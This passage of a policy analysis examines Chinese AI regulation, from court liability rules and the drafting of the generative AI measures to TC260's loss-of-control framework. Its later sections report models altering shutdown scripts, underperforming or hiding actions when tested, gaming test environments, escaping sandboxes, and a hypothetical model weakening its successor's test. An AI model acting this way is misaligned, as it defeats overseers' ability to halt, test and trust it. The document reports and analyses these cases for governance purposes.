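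Article 7 applies this to chatbots and other generative AI services. If a system's output damages someone's reputation or privacy, that person can notify the provider, giving their real identity and initial evidence. The provider becomes liable if it then fails to take timely steps, such as stopping the system from generating the content. A user who deliberately prompts the system to produce harmful content is also liable.

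Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, said providers could not foresee every prompt or check every output for infringement in advance, according to CCTV News' *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026). The CAC requires more prevention. Under its rules, a provider must filter prompts, test its model before launch and act on prohibited output without waiting for a complaint. A company can therefore satisfy the court's test and still fail to meet its primary responsibility.

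The notice rule does not protect a company that ignores an obvious problem. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), an account of the drafting, reports that the court's senior judges wanted to be able to apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code. Under that article, an online provider shares liability if it knew or should have known that a user was violating someone's rights and did nothing. The judges thought that companies that take the profits should also take responsibility.

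The opinion gives injured people two advantages that a complaint to the CAC does not. Under Article 8, they can ask for an injunction before the case is decided, if waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. The court can issue it against the AI provider as well as the user. In copyright cases, a developer that denies infringement has to produce evidence about its training data and how its model works, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). The claimant only has to show that the system produced the content and that it closely resembles their work.

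Because opinions differed too much, the court left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright and whether training a model on copyrighted works without permission is lawful.

The doctrine of coordinated governance does little to explain the notice rule, which the court adapted from the "safe harbour" for internet platforms. American legislators wrote the safe harbour into copyright law in 1998, and China adopted it in 2006. The doctrine fits the CAC's side of the system better, where the state assigns each company its tasks and judges how well it has done them.

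### What discretion does

When a company leaves off a required label, regulators can respond with a private meeting or a shutdown. Companies that cannot predict the response have a reason to do more than the rules require. Their managers also have a personal reason, because they can be prosecuted. According to Yin and colleagues, the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, faced criminal prosecution over pornographic content the AI generated. App stores have a similar incentive to be cautious, since they lose little by rejecting one doubtful app and could get into trouble with the CAC by listing it.

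Indirect evidence also suggests that companies give in to this pressure. TC260's test for excessive refusals would be pointless if companies never blocked too much. *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), a Beijing News commentary on the court's opinion, warns that indiscriminate tightening tends to make companies more conservative without making anyone safer. But neither source measures how much lawful content companies block.

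There is stronger evidence that officials are lenient toward the industry as a whole, because they say so themselves. People's Daily (2026) reports that the court wanted to avoid imposing excessive liability on AI companies at an early stage. The court also generally allows them to train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has refused or would be significantly affected. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Chinese legal experts and industry figures, writing in *Science*, described the exemptions for research and open-source models as friendly to developers.

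It is harder to show that regulators favour particular companies. ByteDance kept its three products while the Sichuan company lost its mini-program. This could reflect favouritism, but the Sichuan company had also skipped a security assessment, and shutting down Jianying would have disrupted far more users. Regulators also publicly named Zhipu and Moonshot, the kind of companies China wants to grow, although naming a company harms it much less than closing its service. A better test would compare large and small companies that committed the same violation, but the CAC publishes too few details of its penalties for outsiders to do this.

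## Who shapes the rules, and whether the doctrine explains them

Xi Jinping does not appear to have written or closely directed any of China's first AI rules. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Matt Sheehan (2023) notes that state media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields but did not do so for these rules. Xi did make some decisions about technology companies himself, such as cancelling the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. On AI, Sheehan thinks Xi set the general direction and made the final decision if one was needed, while people well below him worked out the content.

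That finding covers the rules of 2021 to 2023. The leadership has given AI more attention since then. In April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI in seven years, according to AI Safety in China.

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes how the CAC produces a rule. One of its bureaus writes the first draft with help from outside lawyers and engineers, because the CAC knows more about controlling content than about AI. It may consult over a hundred experts on a single rule, some of whom write passages. The bureau circulates the draft within the CAC and then among other ministries, publishes it for comment, revises it, and sends it to the ministries again.

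### Where particular clauses came from

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food delivery that drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98% of the market, and their algorithms set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic. The article angered the public, and in July 2021 seven agencies told platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. The CAC then added a duty to protect delivery workers to its rules on recommendation algorithms. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the CAC added this duty because of the article.

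Tencent, the owner of WeChat, supplied the term "deep synthesis". Officials had been planning to regulate "deepfakes", which worried companies that hoped to make money from AI-generated media. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute published a report that called the word "deepfakes" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis", a term Chinese state media had never used. The CAC put the new term in the title of its draft rules in January 2022, though Sheehan could not establish how it got there. The report may also have broadened the rules, because it discussed AI-written text and edited images as well as face swaps, and the CAC's rules covered all of them.

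The ban on using algorithms for unfair competition appeared only in the final version of the 2021 rules, which the market regulator had by then agreed to co-sign. Sheehan infers that the regulator asked for it. The algorithm registry has several possible origins. The legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu. An expert the CAC consulted also pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

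These rules grew out of the Party's concern about control over the news, though outsiders changed them a good deal. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The People's Daily published a rebuttal that month and three more attacks on recommendation algorithms in September 2017. In April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for choosing the news, but Toutiao used an algorithm to choose it. Sheehan finds this concern about content in all the early rules, with labour, pricing and competition added later.

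In *State, Society, and Market*, Chen and Xu give society and business a larger part in shaping the rules. Besides child protection, they point to a strong norm against falsehood. In February 2024 a video blogger with millions of followers made up a story that a restaurant worker in Paris had handed her a Chinese pupil's lost homework. Police penalized her for spreading rumours, and all the major platforms banned her permanently. Chen and Xu argue that advertisers and platforms dislike fakery because the public does, and they see no political motive in the case.

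But the platforms also had a legal duty to deal with rumours, and police were already involved, so it is unclear how much they acted for commercial reasons and how much under official pressure. It is similarly hard to isolate official influence in the standards that Chen and Xu cite as evidence that business and civil society are gaining influence. Tencent, the video company Kuaishou and several universities helped to draft a 2022 standard on AI apps for minors. The body that issued it, the China Federation of Internet Societies, works under the CAC's supervision, and its first president was a former deputy head of the CAC. Chen and Xu do show that companies and parents wanted some of these rules, but they have less evidence that either group could have obtained a rule that officials opposed.

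### From the April draft to the July text

The generative AI measures are the best case for studying how a rule changes under pressure. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final text followed in July.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate", and providers must prevent false information | Providers must take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability, as suits the service |
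| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must work to improve these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report it; no three-month deadline |
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Using generative AI to serve the public; research and internal use expressly exempt |
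| Security assessment and filing | All public services | Opinion or mobilization services only |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, correction orders, suspension or closure of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, correction orders and suspension; no fine |

The accuracy clause mattered most. Language models produce false statements that sound plausible, and no developer knew how to prevent this entirely, so every chatbot in China would have immediately broken the draft rule. The three-month deadline would have been expensive to meet. In *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the Asia Society explains that it would have forced companies to adjust models outside their normal development cycle and to keep supporting old ones.

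The change in scope was partly a clarification, since the draft already referred to services for the public, but it removed a real doubt for laboratories and companies building internal tools. Dropping the fine mattered less because the draft's maximum was the most that a departmental rule could ordinarily impose, and officials could still fine companies under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes.

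The CAC gave up little on political content. Both versions require output to reflect the Core Socialist Values, and both treat the provider as the producer of whatever its model generates. Companies got relief from duties they could not meet or could meet only at great expense.

The Asia Society attributes the revisions to scholars and industry. Sheehan, writing just before the final text came out, described an unusually lively debate in workshops, academic articles and corporate lobbying. The CAC published the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the planning commission and the science ministry, co-signed the final measures. Those two bodies exist partly to promote technology, and they probably supported the new Article 6, which encourages companies to share computing power and the government to open up public data.

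Nobody has published a record of who asked for which change. China's economy was weaker that spring than officials had hoped, and ChatGPT had made them anxious about falling behind the United States, so they might have relaxed the draft even if companies had stayed silent.

### Who gets heard

Technical committees give companies their most regular access to regulators. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, led it, and the large platforms attended its workshops. The committee wrote a pledge of self-discipline and a set of technical requirements for recommendation algorithms, and by 2020 the alliance was certifying news apps against those requirements. The committee also asked companies for examples of deepfake software and advice on handling it. This work taught the CAC about the technology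 and gave companies an early view of what the rules might contain. Sheehan cites the committee as an example of what the government calls *xietong zhili*.

Companies also help write national standards through TC260. A firm that can spare engineers for months of meetings has an advantage over a start-up.

Anyone can comment on draft rules, but the influence of those comments is harder to trace. The CAC did not publish the comments on its April 2023 draft or explain which ones it had accepted. Public anger seems to have more effect. The CAC monitors online discussion to censor it, and Sheehan thinks this makes the agency unusually quick to respond. The face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store in 2019, and by November the CAC had issued rules on faked audio and video. Earlier that year, a viral clip that swapped one actress's face for another's led a legislative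 subcommittee to propose new protection for people's likenesses within two months.

Independent campaign groups have no comparable access. Journalists and sociologists spoke for the delivery riders, while police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes. In January 2021 a rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and soon afterwards police arrested a prominent labour organizer. Riders gained some protection from algorithms but no representatives of their own to negotiate over it. No organized group presses for limits on the state's own use of AI either. Sheehan concludes that the rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the Party-state.

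### The unfinished AI law

Scholars have played their most visible role in preparing a national AI law. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would begin drafting the law for the legislature. By August, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, had published its own "model law", which a panel of specialists discussed in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The group proposed a new national AI regulator and a "negative list" of high-risk uses that would need a licence.

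In March 2025 the group released a third version. It kept the licences and added protection for whistleblowers, including people who report that a company has distorted its security assessment. Government departments would have to open a channel for such reports, and employers could not retaliate. The group also wanted to let developers train open-source models on copyrighted online data unless the creators had opted out. AI Safety in China describes the draft as influential but stresses that it has no official status.

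It also competes with other drafts. A group of scholars led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published one in March 2024 that would put extra duties on "critical" AI. Caixin refers to a third version, from Zhejiang University. A ministry can take ideas from any of these drafts but doesn't have to use the text of any of them.

Official work on an AI law has moved slowly. The State Council listed the law again in its 2024 plan, then switched in 2025 to a vaguer promise of legislation for AI's "healthy development". In March 2026 the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to the National People's Congress' *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Two months later the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation and improve the rules on data,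 computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

The NPC Standing Committee's annual legislative plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists AI among the projects that agencies should research and draft, for consideration as circumstances allow, but sets no date. It also commits the legislature to Party leadership in every part of lawmaking. The planning commission promised faster work on an AI law in July, according to the Securities Times, and again in November.

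In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng defends the delay, arguing that China should regulate field by field, learn from court cases and local experiments, and pass a single law once officials understand the technology and its uses well enough. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, also presents local AI regulations as a trial run for national ones. Zhi would also raise algorithm filing and security assessment from ministry rules to a higher legal rank, which would let the state attach heavier penalties to them and might turn filing into an explicit licensing requirement.

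### Testing the doctrine against its rivals

The argument that the doctrine explains these rules begins with timing. The Party published its general formula in 2004 and Xi gave the internet version in April 2018, years before the first algorithm rules. Those rules assigned companies, industry bodies, experts and users roughly the roles in the formula. On this view, other causes may account for individual clauses, but the doctrine better predicts the whole arrangement.

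The dates are correct, but they do not support the doctrine over other explanations of the rules. The Party controlled the news for decades before 2004, and Chinese agencies were keeping registers of websites, books and building projects long before anyone proposed one for algorithms. The campaign against Toutiao began sixteen months before Xi's 2018 speech, so Xi may have been describing what regulators were already doing.

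The doctrine predicts wide consultation, and it predicts the roles in the filing system fairly well. But the April 2023 draft and the July text fit it equally well, so it cannot explain why the July text replaced the draft.

Information control explains several features of the rules that the doctrine does not, including why regulators targeted news feeds and deepfakes first, which services must file, and why chatbots face political tests. It also fits the concessions of 2023, when the CAC relaxed the duty of accuracy but kept the one on socialist values. It is a weaker explanation for the rules on delivery riders and the ban on charging loyal customers more. Officials may have feared unrest over both, but if any clause that calms the public counts as information control, the explanation can't be disproved.

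Industrial policy best explains the 2023 revisions and the exemption for research. It is a weaker explanation for 2021, when the state was punishing its largest technology companies and wiping out much of their market value.

Competition and bargaining among agencies explain why the rules cover such a mix of subjects, since each new co-signer can bring its own concern. They also help explain why the CAC leads. It had made itself the main regulator of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes by 2020, when the Central Committee put both on its list of subjects for legislation. But agencies compete in most governments, and these pressures explain little about what the winning agency will want.

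China has also borrowed from Europe, but mostly in other laws and drafts. Its Personal Information Protection Law takes elements from the EU's data protection regulation, and the Academy's model law resembles the EU's AI Act. Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the AI Act, but the EU was still debating it when the CAC wrote its first algorithm rules. Borrowing explains some of China's regulatory tools, but not the order in which China used them.

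In *High Wire* (2024), a book on China's regulation of its technology companies, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains the timing of regulation as a cycle. Agencies hesitate to act against an industry that the leadership favours. Problems build up until the leaders signal displeasure, and then all the agencies rush to show their zeal. The crackdown damages growth, the leaders signal again, and the agencies retreat.

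Recent history fits Zhang's account well. Sheehan finds that the CAC left much to companies from 2015 to 2019 and became far more forceful from 2020 to 2022. The leniency of July 2023 followed. The doctrine is compatible with each of these phases but predicts none of them. Zhang's account also implies that today's tolerance of AI companies could end abruptly after a serious accident. The account explains less about what the rules contain, because a crackdown could enforce almost any rules.

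The doctrine is most useful for explaining who may take part in making the rules. The Party-state assigns the roles, so an expert the CAC invites can help write a rule, while a strike leader with the same complaint has no role. Neither industrial policy nor rivalry among agencies would lead us to expect regulators to protect riders while police arrested their organizers.

Even this pattern has another possible cause. In a 2013 study of Chinese censorship, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left criticism of the government alone and removed posts that might bring people together to act. An authoritarian government that wants to hear grievances but fears organized groups would do this with or without a doctrine of coordinated governance. The advisers who spoke to Sheehan about the riders' clause cited a magazine article rather than the formula.

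The doctrine therefore explains the division of work better than the rules' requirements, and it may only describe habits of government that would exist without it. If drafters rejected a cheaper or stricter option because it left no work for a participant to whom the doctrine assigns a role, the doctrine would have had an effect of its own.

Comparing sectors within China would also help settle whether information control is the reason regulators combine company self-assessment, filing, industry standards and public reporting. AI for factory inspection or weather forecasting has little influence on public opinion. If regulators in those fields use the same combination, information control cannot be the reason for it.

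The AI law may further test whether the doctrine explains the rules. In November 2025 Xi called for permits to link state supervision with industry self-discipline. If the law replaced filing with licences, over the objections of companies and of agencies that want faster growth, that would suggest that the leadership's wording influences legislation. Lighter duties and more public computing power would suggest that industrial policy is the better explanation. The proposed protection for whistleblowers also matters because it would give people outside the state a right that an agency could not withdraw when their reports became inconvenient.

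## Loss of control and other frontier risks in Chinese policy

In September 2024, TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI might one day compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), this was the first time a Chinese AI safety framework explicitly described a loss-of-control scenario. The committee has published a new version every September since, each time treating the danger as closer. All three versions are guidance and are not legally binding.

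| | Version 1.0 (Sep 2024) | Version 2.0 (Sep 2025) | Version 3.0 (Sep 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle on preventing loss of control | Adds reported cases of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers, and a warning about self-improvement |
| Misuse | Includes access to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Adds criminals who train "malicious models" from open-source ones | Gives AI-driven cyberattacks a category of their own |
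| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A separate category and a long appendix |
| Who should act | Developers, providers and users, in general terms | The same groups, with over 30 measures arranged by stage | The same groups, plus guidance on managing agents |

### From a distant scenario to reported behaviour

In version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 placed loss of control among the "derivative" risks of AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that group also included job losses, data centres' electricity use and the loss of creativity among students who rely on AI. Concordia AI nevertheless judged in *AI Safety in China #17* that TC260 had given frontier risks substantial treatment.

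In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. If AI became more capable gradually, officials could wait for early signs of trouble before writing rules, but a sudden leap would leave no time for that. The committee therefore recommended kill switches and a way to restore earlier versions of a model. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. China Daily reports that Wang said the framework should protect humanity's long-term survival, along with national security and social stability.

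TC260's advice on misuse was thinner. It warned in version 2.0 that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only technical remedy it offered was stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this unsatisfying but considers the acknowledgement of the risk significant. Outside the framework, the government said in a November 2025 white paper on arms control that the dangers of combining AI with dual-use chemicals were increasingly prominent, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

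### Version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Both bodies belong to the CAC, so the text probably reflects the regulator's thinking even though a standards committee issued it.

In the preface, TC260 observes that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It also sees signs that models are starting to improve themselves in a self-accelerating way, and wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human prediction and control. It then sets out five principles:

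1. **Be inclusive and prudent, and ensure safety.** Authorities leave room for mistakes but act promptly on serious risks, including risks to human survival.
2. **Follow the risk and stay agile.** They grade risks, match the response to the grade and keep adjusting as the technology changes.
3. **Combine technology with management.** Developers, service providers and users each have their own responsibilities, with government supervision, industry self-discipline and public oversight around them.
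4. **Cooperate openly.** Countries align their rules and standards, partly through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.
5. **Make applications trustworthy and prevent loss of control.** Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response keep AI under human control at all times.

The committee regards its work on catastrophic risks as unfinished, since it calls for research into guidelines that different parties could agree on.

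TC260 also offers separate guidance for four stages: research and development, building and deployment, operation, and use. The research guidance is mainly for developers, and the deployment and operation guidance is mainly for service providers. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal, while government departments improve rules and standards and monitor the results. The broadcaster describes this arrangement in almost the same words as the 2021 opinions on algorithms, but adds international cooperation as a fifth element.

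The public's role in this formula is hard to apply to severe risks. Users can report a chatbot that insults people, but they can't tell that a model hid its abilities during a laboratory test. Industry bodies have more to offer. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told the broadcaster that these bodies could collect case studies, share news of incidents and draft standards with their members.

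#### Two boxes on models that break the rules

TC260 describes "unintended autonomous behaviour" in a box in the text, drawing on industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Some performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, once they detected that they were being tested. Others exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real outside systems. The committee concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to interrupt a model and the validity of safety tests.

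The committee does not name the models. The last example resembles an intrusion in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents got into systems at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Chinese models have shown similar behaviour. The Straits Times reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox that the British AI Security Institute had built to contain it.

A second box covers cyberattacks that nobody ordered. An agent may have permission to use a network, run programs and change files. If its constraints, sandbox and monitoring are too weak, a mistake in its reasoning can lead directly to a real operation. TC260 notes that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks during research and tests, and have got past the limits of the test environment.

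In the same chapters, the committee lists supply-chain cut-offs caused by foreign export controls as an AI *anquan* risk. The word covers both safety and security, so the list naturally includes both American chip policy and models that deceive their testers, a grouping that would look odd in a Western safety document.

#### Grading and agents

TC260's grading appendix builds on the three factors in its second principle: setting, capability and spread. A frontier AI model can rank high on one factor and low on another. A model that forty researchers use, for example, would rank low on spread and possibly high on capability, so its grade would depend on how an assessor combined the factors.

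The appendix on managing agents is three times as long as the one on grading. In the main text, TC260 divides agent risks into four kinds. If the Hangzhou start-up's trip planner from the earlier example could also make bookings, they might look like this:

- **Identity and permissions:** the agent charges a company card that it had permission only to view.
- **Reasoning and planning:** it takes "get me home as cheaply as possible" to mean a 31-hour journey with three changes.
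- **Tools:** a hotel's booking tool returns false data, and the agent pays for a room that does not exist.
- **Memory:** it stores a passport number longer than it should, and an attacker extracts it.

These are mostly ordinary failures that could cost a company a lot of money without anyone losing control of AI in the larger sense. TC260 had already taken this practical approach in a 90-page report on agents earlier in 2026. According to AI Safety in China, TC260 identified 11 threats, mainly near-term ones such as data leaks, but also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

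#### What a non-binding framework can do

In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes version 3.0 as "not mandatory" but a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies. A company that ignored the framework and then had a serious incident might therefore find it harder to show that it had met its primary responsibility. Any penalty would still have to be based on a law or a departmental rule.

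Xi gave the subject more political weight in July 2026, when he said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. Contributors to a DigiChina forum identified the speech as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. They cautioned that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and found it unclear whether the leaders worry about AI that pursues its own goals. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded before the speech, thought officials had opened the topic for discussion but had not yet settled on a position.

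### Steps towards rules and tests

Chinese agencies have started to turn these concerns into procedures, but most of the results are voluntary or unfinished.

| Step | Date | Legal status | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency plan | Feb 2025 | Government plan that directs officials | Mentions AI safety in general |
| TC260 guide to AI emergency response | Sep 2025 | Voluntary practice guide | Not addressed explicitly |
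| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | Feb 2026 | Set of tests without legal force | Tested directly |
| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy opinion that cannot create penalties | Names "operational loss of control" |
| Industry ministry's safety benchmark | Jul 2026 | Under construction, without legal force | Not one of its six dimensions |
| Draft standard on grading AI applications | Jul 2026 | Draft national standard, not in force | Possible through its measure of autonomy |
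| Life-cycle safety standards | Announced Nov 2026 | Plan without a published text or date | Reported aim |

**Emergency planning.** The government's revised emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI safety alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. That September, TC260 issued a guide for companies on classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents. *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks. It would be more useful to a company whose chatbot leaked customer data than to one whose agent copied itself to a server abroad.

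CAC rules in force since November 2025 also require most network operators to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. The rules concern cybersecurity rather than AI, so companies would probably not have to report a dangerous test result that caused no incident.

The CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued opinions on AI agents in May 2026. The agencies want developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, and they want users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. But users get little benefit from an agent if they have to approve every step, and they have only nominal control if they approve everything without reading it.

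In June, Xinhua's website and CAICT published a more detailed guide for assistant-type agents. According to Xinhua's website, the guide grades agents' protection from L1, basic compliance, to L5, which should withstand advanced and persistent attacks. It calls for sandboxes, human review of dangerous operations and, in finance, human review of every action that moves money. It also recommends connecting agents to an authoritative knowledge base, which Xinhua supplies. The guide has no legal force.

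**Benchmarks.** Two institutions linked to the industry ministry are working on quite different tests. One of them, CAICT, added "frontier safety" to its benchmark in February 2026, including self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

In July the ministry's industrial information security centre began recruiting partners to build another benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard for generative AI also lists 31 risks in five groups, so the centre is probably building tests for that list, which has no item on loss of control.

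Officials admit that testing is weak. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, said the drafters have in mind a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks.

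TC260's draft standard of 15 July 2026 would give developers and operators a common method for grading AI applications. They would judge the likelihood and severity of harm from the setting, the task, and the system's capability and autonomy. The five levels run from "low" to "extraordinarily major", and the strictest applicable level determines the overall grade, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). An agent that posed a low risk to information but a major one to a factory would therefore be graded major. This is a sensible way to treat rare but severe dangers, because a good score on one risk cannot offset a bad score on another, as it can in the tests for chatbots.

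**Life-cycle standards.** In November 2026 the planning commission announced safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports, describes them as partly a response to the possibility that AI could escape human control. The standards would probably apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The commission also promised to review them regularly and replace outdated provisions. It has not said whether they would be mandatory or recommended, so it is unclear whether laboratories could decline to follow them.

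Chinese regulators thus treat political content and loss of control very differently. Before launch, officials question a chatbot about politics and can keep it offline until its answers satisfy them, but no binding rule requires a comparable test for deception or resistance to shutdown. Information control can explain this contrast, and industrial policy can help explain why agencies have been slow to add expensive tests. The doctrine of coordinated governance explains neither, since it would assign roles the same way for both kinds of risk.

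### The gap before release and after download

China's enforceable AI duties apply mainly to services that companies offer to the public, not to models kept in-house. But a model that improves itself would do so mainly inside a laboratory, and a model whose weights anyone can download may cause harm outside any registered service. On this argument, the binding rules fail to cover some severe risks that arise before a model is offered to the public or after its weights are released.

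#### A model that never leaves the laboratory

A laboratory in Beijing might keep a powerful model in-house, where its researchers use it to write training code and run experiments. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to a company's internal systems in time to prevent serious harm. For example, the model might weaken a test that its successor has to pass, and the researchers might discover this only after they had started to rely on the successor.

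The laboratory would not have to file the model or give officials test accounts. TC260's guidance on research and development would apply only as advice. The 2026 ethics measures are broader because they cover research, though the laboratory's own ethics committee would normally do the review. Outside experts are involved only in listed kinds of high-risk project, and an internal coding agent does not clearly fit any of them.

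The Cybersecurity Law applies to companies that run networks, whether or not they serve the public. If the model broke into another company's computers, the laboratory would probably have to report it. But that duty begins only after the damage and depends on the laboratory noticing, which it might not if the model conceals what it has done, as models do in some of TC260's examples.

There is therefore a partial gap in this case. Life-cycle standards could close much of it if they covered internal use and companies had to follow them.

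China is not unusual in regulating AI mainly at release. The European Union's AI Act also exempts much research and development before a company puts a model on the market. A 2025 California law goes further by requiring large developers to submit summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

#### A model that anyone can download

Now suppose the laboratory publishes the weights after all. If it also runs a public chatbot on the same model, officials have probably tested that chatbot, though perhaps mainly with the company's filters on. Guangzhou also asks for an account without the usual content filters. Someone who downloads the model gets none of the filters on the company's servers.

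The provider's guardrails can make a large difference. In a Concordia AI evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without them and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

People who download a model can also retrain it to remove its refusals. A Chinese company that offered the altered model to the public would have to complete its own filing, but a criminal running it on private computers would not do so. When Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the published weights, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The model had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Zhipu argued that defenders, like attackers, needed open tools.

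TC260 warns in version 3.0 that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that a developer cannot repair every copy. A presenter on China's state television said the committee had also drawn red lines for people who download and use such models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). These red lines place part of the responsibility for safety on users whom developers cannot supervise, many of whom live outside China.

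The committee also criticizes closed models because their makers alone design the safety mechanisms, which outsiders struggle to audit and users cannot adjust. State Security Minister Chen Yixin named closed American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. Officials who share these concerns have a reason to want capable open models at home that security teams can inspect and modify.

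Officials have so far allowed the leading open-weight releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Beijing found it tolerable to let anyone download DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Open models have brought Chinese technology into products around the world and improved the country's reputation among developers. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that government support had contributed substantially to this success, but saw no guarantee that the support would continue. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that by July 2026 policy analysts were warning that regulation might soon change.

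The China Media Project is more sceptical of the whole effort. It asks why a country so committed to regulating AI lags behind the United States in protecting its models against misuse, and wants outsiders to judge China's rules by observable results. Open release explains some of that lag, because American companies that keep their weights closed can also keep their filters in place, but it does not excuse a developer that puts weak safeguards on its own hosted service.

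#### Can the state reach companies by other means?

A defender of the Chinese system could reply that the gap is mostly in the written rules. Officials do not need a rule on frontier AI to summon a company's managers, and the Party has branches inside many private companies. The state also influences companies' access to computing power, finance and stock market listings. It can restrict exports, and new controls on AI exports appeared in autumn 2026, although Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases. A laboratory would almost certainly stop training a model if the leadership wanted it to.

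This reply is convincing about the state's power to intervene, but less so about its knowledge. Officials can stop a dangerous experiment only if someone tells them about it and they understand what they hear. A Party secretary at the laboratory may be as unaware as the managers that a model is concealing its abilities. Informal power also gives companies little guidance in advance. An engineer who finds a worrying result has no set threshold for reporting it, and may expect that reporting it will get the team in trouble.

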